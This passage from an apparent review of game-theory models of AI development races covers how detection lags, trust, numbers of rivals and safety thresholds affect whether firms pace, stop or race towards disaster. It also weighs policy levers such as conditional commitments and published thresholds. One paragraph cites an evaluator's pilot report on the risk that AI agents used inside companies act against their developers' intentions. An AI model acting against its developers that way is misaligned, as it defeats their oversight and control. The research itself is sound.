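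Companies have other reasons for secrecy. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model firms that can disclose an interim breakthrough or keep it to themselves. Very large rewards for winning discourage disclosure, and so does strong legal protection for firms that were already using an invention privately. Kim and Poggi count this secrecy as a loss, because rivals learn less from each other and innovation slows. In a race towards disaster, slower innovation might be welcome, but secrecy also hides the breaches that pacing firms need to see. An evaluator could perhaps expose breaches without helping rivals innovate faster, by reporting how capable a model is but not how the company built it.

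Short information lags can also help firms hold back together when they face no shared disaster. *Strategic R&D Investment Under Uncertainty* studies this in information technology projects. If firms learn of each other's moves quickly enough, the threat of retaliation lets them collude and invest later than a firm with no rivals would. They rush to invest first if they learn slowly. The transparency that lets AI firms slow down for safety could therefore also let them delay when there is no danger.

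Fudenberg and Koh cite a May 2026 report by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, as evidence of a gap between internal and deployed capabilities. They don't estimate how long the lag is, so we can't tell whether it is above or below L* for any real pair of companies.

METR's report is a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside companies act against their developers' intentions, but in the model a system is harmless until a firm releases it. If hidden systems are dangerous too, a firm that cheats bears some of the danger before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. However, its rival is then exposed to a danger it cannot see, and the firms would have to keep their internal systems at the safety threshold as well as their products.

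### When a firm stops and nobody notices

Pacing firms worry that a rival has secretly sped up, whereas in the irreversible model, a firm considering stopping for good wants its rival to learn quickly that it has stopped. Evidence of a stop should be easier to get, because a firm that has really stopped has every reason to provide it.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that when a firm stops, its rival finds out after a random lag. The detection rate, ω, is the chance per unit of time that the news arrives, so the average lag is 1/ω. The rival then knows for certain that the firm has stopped, but not when. Until the news arrives, the rival can't tell whether the firm is still racing or has already stopped.

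Their example uses the exponential profits from section 2, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, a discount rate of 0.1, and a constant hazard of 1 as long as either firm is developing. If one unit of time is a year, the chance of disaster in the first year of a race is 63 per cent. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of only 0.5, well below the hazard, so a lone firm would stop at once. The ceiling from section 5 is therefore at the starting point, and neither firm would develop at all if each could observe the other instantly.

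Each firm gets 10 times its current annual profit if both stop immediately, but 1.18 times if both race forever. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74 times, because it no longer grows, its rival takes its business and the danger continues.

Now suppose a firm stops first and its rival races until it notices. The firm starts with the 0.74 and, if the news arrives before a disaster, moves up to the value of a joint stop. In total it gets

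0.74 + [ω/(ω + r + λ + β)] × (1/r − 0.74)

The fraction is the chance that the rival notices in time, reduced for discounting and for the business lost while waiting. With an average lag of one year, stopping first is worth 4.68, about four times as much as racing forever.

Stopping first and racing forever are worth the same when the detection rate is

ω = rα/(λ − α + β)

In the example this is 1/15, an average lag of 15 years. Below this rate, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, and a disaster is then certain. (The example breaks a condition stated in the paper, that r must exceed α − β, but these values are all finite without it.)

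The critical lag is 15 years, even though a race lasts only one year on average before disaster. With a lag that long, the chance that the rival notices in time is 1 in 16, but the firm stops anyway because a safe future is worth so much more than a race that will probably soon be over. If the hazard were 0.6, racing would be worth more, and the critical lag would fall to 7 years.

Firms also need faster detection if the discount rate or α is higher, while slower detection is enough if β is larger. As in section 3, making the technology less dangerous can make coordination harder.

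If each firm expects the other to stop immediately, both do best to stop immediately, no matter how slow detection is. But below the critical detection rate, there is also an equilibrium in which both race forever.

### Waiting for the other firm to stop

In this example, firms eventually stop in every equilibrium if detection is faster than the critical rate. They may still delay, because each would rather stop second. Economists call this a war of attrition: each side waits for the other to give in, and both incur losses until one does.

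Suppose a firm finds out that its rival has stopped after an average lag of a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The firm that stops first gets 8.90. The other gains ground by racing until it finds out, and gets 9.53, so the advantage of going second is 0.63. Each month of joint racing reduces a firm's payoff by about the same amount, so it isn't worth holding out for long. With an average lag of a hundredth of a year, the advantage shrinks to 0.07, and a firm has even less reason to wait.

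Fudenberg and Koh generalise this comparison in their Proposition 9, which bounds how far the frontier can pass the ceiling. They assume that a rival's progress does at least a minimum amount of damage to a firm's profits, and that neither this damage nor the hazard grows without limit. If detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most a constant multiple of the average detection lag. This bound holds in every equilibrium, so the expected overshoot falls to zero as detection becomes instant.

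For the example, the formula gives an expected overshoot of at most

1/ω + 13.6/(ω − 18.3)

years of development. With an average lag of a day, that is about 15 days. With a lag of a week it is about five months, which is a long time to race at a hazard of 1 per year. If the average lag is more than about 20 days, the formula gives no limit at all, even though firms in this example eventually stop with lags of up to 15 years. The bound is loose because it has to hold for many kinds of profits and hazards, so actual delays may be much shorter.

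Fast detection is more effective here than a short lag is in the moving-threshold model, where both firms racing is always an equilibrium outcome. This is because a firm that stops for good gives its rival a lasting reason to stop too, whereas a firm that only slows down does not.

### A rival that may never stop

This reasoning still depends on each firm being certain that its rival will follow. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise a committed racer, which never stops, whatever its rival does. Neither firm knows which type the other is. In the July version of the paper, they use "trust" for the belief that a rival is rational and "transparency" for the speed of detection.

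The odds p/(1 − p) measure trust. Odds of 1 mean a probability p of 50 per cent, and odds of 0.09 mean about 8.3 per cent.

Two rational firms can avoid a race if they stop together at a date both expect, or if one stops first and waits for the other to notice. The next table gives a firm's payoffs, using the same numbers as before and an average detection lag of two years.

| What happens | Payoff |
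|---|---|
| Both firms race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |
| The firm stops first and its rival stops on noticing | 3.24 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm races until it notices | 5.45 |
| Both firms stop together | 10 |

Under either plan, stopping lowers a firm's payoff by 0.44, from 1.18 to 0.74, if its rival turns out to be a committed racer. The plans differ in how much the firm gains by stopping if its rival is rational.

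If the firms are supposed to stop together, each may be tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Doing so lowers its payoff by 4.55, from 10 to 5.45, if the rival is rational, but raises it by 0.44 if the rival is committed to racing. The firm therefore stops on schedule only if the odds that its rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55, or about 0.096.

A firm will stop first only if it prefers that to a permanent race. By stopping first, it gains 2.07 if its rival is rational (3.24 minus 1.18, before rounding) and loses 0.44 if not, so the odds that the rival is rational must be at least 0.44/2.07, or about 0.21. Stopping first requires more trust because the rival will follow only after a delay.

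The two limits divide trust into three zones, described in Proposition 10.

| Zone | Probability that the rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Below 8.7% | In every equilibrium, both firms race forever |
| Medium trust | 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms can stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium |
| High trust | Above 17.4% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium there is a limit on how likely two rational firms are to race forever |

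In the high-trust zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the upper trust limit to the actual odds. Suppose a firm, if rational, would race forever with a probability greater than this ratio. Its rival would continue to think it likely enough that the firm was rational and would stop as soon as it saw another firm stop, so the rival would stop first. A race between two rational firms can therefore go on forever only if each holds out with a probability no higher than the ratio, and the chance that both do so is at most its square.

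At a probability of 50 per cent, for example, the odds are 1 and the limit is 0.21 squared, or about 4 per cent. At 90 per cent, the limit is less than 0.1 per cent.

These figures apply only when both firms are rational. If either is a committed racer, development never ends and a disaster is certain. If each firm has a 50 per cent chance of being rational, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one is a committed racer. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being rational, the risk is still 19 per cent. No detection system can reduce this part of the risk, because it does not come from a failure to coordinate.

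### Why faster detection can backfire

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If firms were relying on stopping together, this second effect can undo their coordination. In some earlier models of AI races, better information can also raise the risk (see section 7).

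Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09, meaning that each firm thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational. The table shows what each plan is worth on average, assuming that a rational rival stops at once if the firm waits for proof, and races until it notices that the firm has stopped if the firm stops first.

| Average detection lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
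|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 2.5 years, proof takes so long that a firm does slightly better by stopping on schedule than by waiting for it, so rational firms can stop together. With a lag of one year, a firm does better by waiting for proof, so neither stops on schedule. Neither stops first either, because that is still worth less than racing, so they race forever in every equilibrium. With a lag of six months, stopping first is worth more than racing.

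The switches come at detection rates of about 0.43 and 1.79, or average lags of 2.3 years and just under seven months. The outcome that faster detection restores differs slightly from the one it removed. Even with a lag of six months, a firm would rather wait for proof than stop on schedule. Rational firms can avoid disaster if one stops first and the other follows, but each would prefer the other to go first.

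The recovery is also weak. With a six-month detection lag, Proposition 10 guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most 90 per cent. Even instant detection would lower that limit only to 30 per cent.

At this level of trust, faster detection first destroys coordination and later restores it, but that coordination could prevent fewer than one disaster in a hundred. If each firm is rational with a probability of 8.3 per cent, both are rational only 0.7 per cent of the time. In the other 99.3 per cent of cases, at least one firm is committed to racing and disaster is certain, however fast detection is.

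In the example, faster detection has this double effect only if the probability that a rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, faster detection takes firms directly from being able to stop together to being willing to stop first. Below about 5 per cent, firms race forever, however fast detection is.

With a less dangerous technology, the same effect appears at more plausible levels of trust. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, it appears when each firm is about 34 to 42 per cent likely to be rational. Suppose the figure is 38 per cent. With an average lag of four years, rational firms can stop together. With a lag of 2.5 years, they race forever in every equilibrium, and with a lag of one year, they will stop first rather than race forever. The chance that both firms are rational is now 14 per cent, so whether they coordinate matters more. Improving monitoring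 only enough to cut the lag from four years to 2.5 could lose them the chance to stop together.

A committed racer can be rational. In the original example, a firm that estimated the hazard at 0.45 a year instead of 1 would never choose to stop, because it would expect its profit growth, at a rate of 0.5, to outweigh the danger. Its rival could not tell it apart from a firm that races for no reason. Evidence about the hazard might persuade it to stop, but proof that its rival had stopped would not.

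## Do other models of AI races reach the same conclusions?

In most models of AI races, competing developers take more risk than they would choose together. The models differ on whether it helps if rivals know each other's positions, whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, and whether greater danger makes developers more careful. Two assumptions in Fudenberg and Koh's main models explain much of the difference. Their firms can respond to each other during the race, and the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. Most other models drop at least one of these.

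### Teams that choose their safety once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the danger depends only on the winner's safety level.

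A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with skimping on safety. Giving up all safety adds one point to a team's score, which matters a lot when capabilities differ by 0.3 and very little when they differ by 3.

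Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If the stronger team chooses safety s, the weaker one can overtake it only with a safety level below s − 0.3. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − 0.3 to the weaker team, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, so it stays behind as long as s is no more than 0.3/e.

With an enmity of 1, the stronger team can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 and still win, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The stronger team always wins, but the risk it takes depends on how close the weaker team is and how much the weaker team minds losing.

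The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four cases, averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Case | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
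| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Compared with the first row, the chance of disaster is higher with more teams and lower with less enmity or a greater role for skill. Less enmity and a greater role for skill reduce the risk throughout the model, but adding teams doesn't always increase it. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If skill matters enough, adding teams therefore makes disaster less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

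The teams also harm themselves by racing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give a formula for each team's average payoff when all capabilities are public. In the first row of the table, that payoff is 0.24. If both teams chose full safety, each would win half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. But the teams choose only once, so neither can hold the other to full safety by threatening to race later, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's moving-threshold model.

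### When knowing a rival's capability raises the risk

In every row of the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that knowledge itself causes harm.

In the first case, two teams that know nothing both choose a safety level of 0.75, and their possible scores are spread over a range of 1.5. If each team knows its own capability, in equilibrium it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so a stronger team chooses more safety than a weaker one. This halves the range of possible scores. A small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by twice as much, which gives both teams a stronger reason to reduce safety.

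When all capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the two best teams, because a small gap forces the leader to take risks that a large one would let it avoid. When enmity is low, public information can be safer than private, as in the third row of the table.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states competing over a military technology. It adds a decisiveness parameter, m, which controls how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the number 2.718. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99 per cent chance when m is 10.

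Suppose both capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum. The payoffs in this model then give the following chances of disaster.

| Gap in capability | Decisiveness of 4 | Decisiveness of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 58% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% |

If two states discover that they are equally capable, they cut safety to win, and they cut it further when a small lead is more decisive. If they discover a large gap in capability, they compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger unless a small lead is highly decisive, so disaster is otherwise less likely when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

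They illustrate the calming effect with the race for the atomic bomb. The American programme went ahead partly because its scientists feared Germany was close to building its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the programme if he had known that Germany would fail.

AI companies already know a good deal about their own capabilities, so comparing private with public information is more useful than considering total ignorance. Their race is less decisive if a company a few months behind can still win the market. In that case, Emery-Xu and colleagues' result suggests that companies would be safer knowing how capable their rivals are.

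However, the information in these two models is about a rival's capability, whereas pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on firms seeing and responding to a rival's conduct. Firms that choose only once cannot respond in this way. The information hazard is therefore not a general argument against letting AI companies monitor each other. Faster detection could also backfire in section 6, but only because firms then waited for proof that their rival had stopped.

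### Why more firms usually make the race riskier

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they put a larger share of it into speed.

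A firm's safety work does the most good if that firm reaches AGI first. With more rivals, each firm is less likely to be first, so it has less reason to spend on safety and more reason to hurry. Together, the firms then develop AGI faster, and doom is more likely when it arrives.

In Gan's model, introduced in section 2, each additional lab brings its own computing power rather than taking a share of a fixed total, and racing still becomes more intense. With two labs, each puts 11 per cent of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, each puts in 50 per cent, and the chance is 75 per cent. With four, each puts in the maximum of 95 per cent, and the chance is 81 per cent.

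In these calculations, Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may put less into research as others join, because the prize is spread over more competitors and a head start is worth less to each. Total danger still rises in all Gan's calibrated cases, which run from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

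Fudenberg and Koh's moving-threshold model has only two firms, so we can't use it to study how the number of rivals matters. *Racing to Ruin* allows more, and section 5's market-share example illustrates the effect. A firm level with one rival can still win half the market, compared with two thirds for a firm level with two rivals. If the share formula extends to three firms in the natural way, each has more to gain from moving ahead, so the ceiling rises from 3.47 to about 3.94 and the chance of disaster by the ceiling rises from 78 to 85 per cent.

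### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

Gan separates the reasons for racing more fully than the other authors do. The model follows labs from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. Otherwise, each lab ends up with a business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by about 2.5.

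Slowing down gives safety research more time. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the accumulated hazard. If all N labs delay by a month, they gain V and lose only a month's discounting, r, since no lab falls behind. They are therefore better off slowing down together as long as V is greater than r.

A lab that slows down alone reduces only its own part of the danger, which is V/N. It gives up a month's discounting and some of its chance of winning the prize. Let κ be the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and π the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The lab is willing to slow down only if

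V/N > r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π. The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle for accepting another month of delay. In Gan's base case, with three labs, it has these parts:

| Reason for speed | Formula | Size, per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality: a lab ignores the danger it creates for the others | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

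The total is about 8.3 per cent a month, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes the hazard externality or the contest. (The 37 months come from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to the final stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
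| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed.

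The contest looks so important partly because Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and then makes the contest strong enough to explain that figure. Discounting and the hazard externality together explain only 0.75 per cent a month, so the contest has to account for the rest. Those two forces are therefore too weak to explain such a fast race in this model, but the result isn't evidence of how strongly real labs value being first.

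The result also depends on the assumed danger. If a full-speed race had a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest would explain 44 per cent of the gap on average. If safety research added no knowledge over time, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, so in the calibrated model neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development.

Gan's model also differs from Fudenberg and Koh's moving-threshold model on what one firm can achieve by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down while level with a racing rival removes none of the danger, because the rival still sets the frontier. In Gan's model, each lab is a separate source of danger. If one of three labs adopts the common rule's research share, the other two slow to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction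 the rule would achieve if all three labs followed it.

### When the laggard is the dangerous one

In Fudenberg and Koh's moving-threshold model, a trailing firm can race without adding to the danger until it catches up. This would not hold if the danger came from using a technology that its developer does not yet understand, because a less advanced developer could then cause a disaster by deploying too early.

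In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study this possibility for two competing states. Both states gain technical knowledge over time, at a rate that depends partly on luck, so the laggard may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a shared disaster.

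The laggard holds back if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners. The danger then rises if the laggard catches up. But a hostile laggard that is only somewhat behind may see a reckless deployment as its only chance to win, and the leader may take greater risks to act first. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. Higher enmity never lowers the danger in this model.

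An example from Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion. With a decisiveness of 4 and a capability gap of 0.5, the stronger state chooses a safety level of 0.72 and the weaker one chooses 0.38. The weaker state still wins about a third of the time, so its low safety level affects the overall risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the loser has no influence on safety.

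In section 3, by contrast, an uneven race was dangerous because the leader was unwilling to give up a large advantage. A policy that helped a laggard catch up could reduce the risk in either model, but it would be a mistake if the laggard had already stopped competing.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute also treat the laggard as the problem in one of four situations. According to a September 2026 column in The New Indian Express, their model has two players and four parameters: the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In "Safe Harmony" both players pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both would rather pause, but each fears being the only one to do so, as in section 1's assurance game. In "Subversion" the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. Subversion ends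 when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more costly. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, the leader may also wait, but the follower slows down once it has caught up.

### Does greater danger make developers more careful?

A higher hazard can restrain the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models. In two other models, firms can keep racing even when they expect success to leave them worse off.

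Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. As more firms enter and put less into safety, the risk of doom rises until it outweighs the prize. Firms still race beyond that point, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose success is worth 10 to the firm that reaches AGI first and doom means a loss of 30 for every firm. If the chance of doom is 20 per cent, getting there first is worth 8 − 6, or 2. If the chance rises to 30 per cent, getting there first is worth 7 − 9, or −2, and all the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival gets there first with the same 30 per cent chance of doom, the firm gets −9. The firm therefore races, because −2 is better than −9. Dziuda, who co-developed the model, gives the same reason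 in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom when AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, developers can put more into safety as well as capability, which can lower the risk. With many, the pressure to arrive first is stronger, and the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry, though it would also delay AGI, which could be valuable if outside researchers used the time to find better safety methods.

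*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which competition pushes firms to deploy as soon as possible even though they expect to lose from doing so. The model uses real options theory, which measures the value of being able to wait before investing. Waiting loses most of its value in a race where the winner takes almost all of the prize.

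The region grows as the damage from a catastrophe increases. In the illustration above, raising that damage from 30 to 300 makes AGI far worse for everyone, but arriving first is still worth 7 more than arriving second. A firm that expects its rival to continue therefore makes the same choice as before, and more of the races firms enter have a negative expected value.

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, so racing can't be worth less than zero. The firms respond to danger because each has a safe alternative if its rival also holds back. A firm that expects its rival to continue regardless has no safe alternative, and making the disaster more severe doesn't by itself create one.

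Making the technology safer can also lead competitors to take more risk. In section 3, cutting the hazard by two thirds led pacing firms to race. Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect, which they call risk compensation. Suppose a state is using a cautious version with a 5 per cent chance of disaster because the more powerful version has a 40 per cent chance. If researchers cut the 40 per cent to 20 and the state switches, the danger rises from 5 to 20 per cent. If they cut it to 4 per cent, the state switches and the danger falls from 5 to 4 per cent. In Stafford and colleagues' model, further safety improvements always reduce the danger once the technology is safe enough, and this point comes sooner when enmity is high.

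Risk compensation is usually only partial in Gan's calculations. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their original speed. Because they respond by racing faster, it falls only to 66 per cent. A safety improvement is more likely to backfire when developers are holding back because of the danger than when they are already racing.

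### Where the models agree and conflict

| | Main agreement | Main conflict | Assumption behind the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | More rivals usually mean more danger | More teams can make a disaster less likely for Armstrong and colleagues, but not in Gan's calibrated cases | Whether danger depends only on the winner, who is less likely to be weak in a large field, or on every lab |
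| Information | Learning that a rival is close can increase risk-taking | Public information is usually safer than private information for Emery-Xu and colleagues, but not for Armstrong and colleagues at maximum enmity; Fudenberg and Koh's firms often need it to pace | Whether a small lead decides the race, and whether firms can respond to what they see |
| Size of the lead | A leader can be more careful if its rival is too far behind to threaten it, when safety costs speed | A large lead can make Fudenberg and Koh's leader race forever; Stafford and colleagues find that a hostile laggard may be the main danger | Whether danger comes from the most advanced system or from deploying one too early |
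| Level of risk | Making the technology safer can encourage faster or riskier development | A higher hazard can stop Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but greater damage widens the suicide region in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Whether a firm that holds back can expect its rival to do the same |

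## What could move firms from racing to pacing?

Whether a policy can slow AI firms down depends on why they are racing. With the base example's profits and a safety speed g of 0.5, the two cutoffs from section 3 are 0.5 and 1. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so a policy has to change what they earn. At 0.5 or above, two firms that are level in the race are at least as well off pacing together, so a policy may only need to make each firm confident that the other will pace.

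The table lists what each measure changes and the hazard at which it can help. It assumes that the hazard is constant above the safety threshold and therefore equal to the effective hazard.

| Measure | What it changes | Hazard at which it can help |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety threshold | What each firm expects of the other | 0.5 or more |
| One firm's promise to pace whatever happens | The rival's best response | 1 or more |
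| A promise to pace as long as the rival does | What the rival can gain by racing | 0.5 or more |
| Faster safety research | Both cutoffs | Any, if the speed-up is large enough |
| A risk that the whole industry is shut down | The effective hazard | Any, if the risk is large enough |
| Pooled profits | What a lead is worth | 0.5 or more |
| A levy that takes a larger share as profits grow | Both cutoffs | Any, if the levy is steep enough |

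Fudenberg and Koh analyse faster safety research and a higher hazard, but they don't model sanctions, levies or pooled profits. The claims below about those three measures are inferences from their formulas.

### A threshold that both firms can see

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly where the danger begins. In practice, two firms might estimate it separately and disagree. Suppose firm A's estimate is 0.05 lower than firm B's, and B paces along its own estimate. A would see this as a breach. Under section 4's grim trigger, even the smallest departure starts a permanent race, so the firms would race although both had meant to pace.

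A single published threshold avoids this misunderstanding. Where racing and pacing are both equilibria, it can also lead each firm to expect the other to pace, and a firm that expects its rival to respect the threshold does best to respect it too. Below the lower cutoff, publishing the threshold achieves nothing, because both firms would cross it even knowing exactly what it meant.

The published figure also has to be about right. If it is 0.1 too high, firms that follow it stay 0.1 above the true threshold forever. In the base example, they would face a constant hazard of 0.64, or a 47 per cent chance of disaster per unit of time.

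A cautious regulator might therefore publish a standard some distance, m, below the true threshold. Firms that pace along it still earn 0.400, since their profits grow at the same rate. But a firm that breaks away can now race in safety until it reaches the true threshold. If the hazard above that is 0.9 and the rival responds by racing too, breaking away is worth

0.5 − 0.155 × e^(−4m)

This exceeds 0.400 once m is above about 0.11. At a hazard of 0.6 the largest margin that holds is about 0.04, and at 0.5 no margin holds. These margins hold only if the firms would respond to a breach by racing permanently. If they would settle at the true threshold and pace there, both would gain from the breach, so neither has a reason to respect the margin. A regulator who wants a wide safety margin therefore cannot rely on the firms' own interests alone.

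### Promises to slow down

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off (UChicago Harris, 2026). This seems to contradict section 3, where a leader that slowed down alone at an effective hazard of 0.9 lost money.

The two models differ in how rivals respond when one firm slows down. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the rivals become more likely to reach AGI first, so they have more reason to invest in safety and less reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms don't divide their resources between speed and safety, so a firm that slows down leaves the lead to its rival.

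Suppose firm A commits to pacing forever, starting from a safety tie, whatever firm B does. B can either pace too or race alone and keep its growing lead. The table gives the payoffs at four constant hazards.

| Hazard | B paces too | B races alone | What A gets if B chooses the better option | What A gets if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.294 | 0.417 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.278 | 0.385 |
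| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.256 | 0.345 |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.323 |

Suppose A promises to pace whatever B does. If the hazard is below 1, B races anyway. A ends up poorer than if both had raced, and nobody is safer, because B pushes the frontier just as far on its own. The promise works when the hazard is above 1, because B then prefers to pace. Unconditional restraint is therefore useful mainly when the danger is great enough that a rival would not want to race alone.

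Gan finds that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Their chances of winning the commercial prize rise, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down. But a head start changes a lab's odds most when its chance of winning is near one half. With three or more equal labs, each lab's chance starts below one half, so one lab's slowdown gives the others a reason to speed up by moving them closer to the point where extra speed improves their odds most.

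The first effect is stronger if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's existing business, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, this condition always holds. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the business, and with five labs, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the other labs speed up when one lab slows down a little.

Larger cuts by one lab make its rivals slow down slightly in Gan's base case. If one of three labs cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50 to 10 per cent, the others cut theirs to 46 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 per cent. If all three cut to 10 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 52 per cent. But they would not keep to this voluntarily, because each would gain by speeding up again.

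A conditional promise works over a wider range. Suppose A promises to pace as long as B does and to race otherwise. B can no longer get the payoff from being the only firm to race, so the promise can work from the lower cutoff of 0.5 upwards, instead of from 1. A also risks much less, because if B races, A races too.

This assumes that A sees what B is doing. If B could race in secret for long enough, it would again get the payoff from racing alone, which is why the embedded evaluators in section 6 matter.

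In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but they made no promise about what they would do if a rival broke it. In Fudenberg and Koh's irreversible model, a firm at the ceiling does not need such a promise, because its rival will stop too. Below the ceiling, stopping alone has the same weakness as an unconditional promise to pace.

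Firms could also put the condition in a contract. Bova and colleagues recommend an assurance contract for a related kind of pledge. A firm can sign at any time, but the contract takes effect only when every competitor has signed. The first firm to sign therefore loses nothing if the others refuse. If a court could enforce it, a contract to pace could bind firms that would otherwise be tempted to cheat. Below the lower cutoff, a firm that cares only about its profits would not sign, because it prefers the joint race.

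### Speeding up safety research

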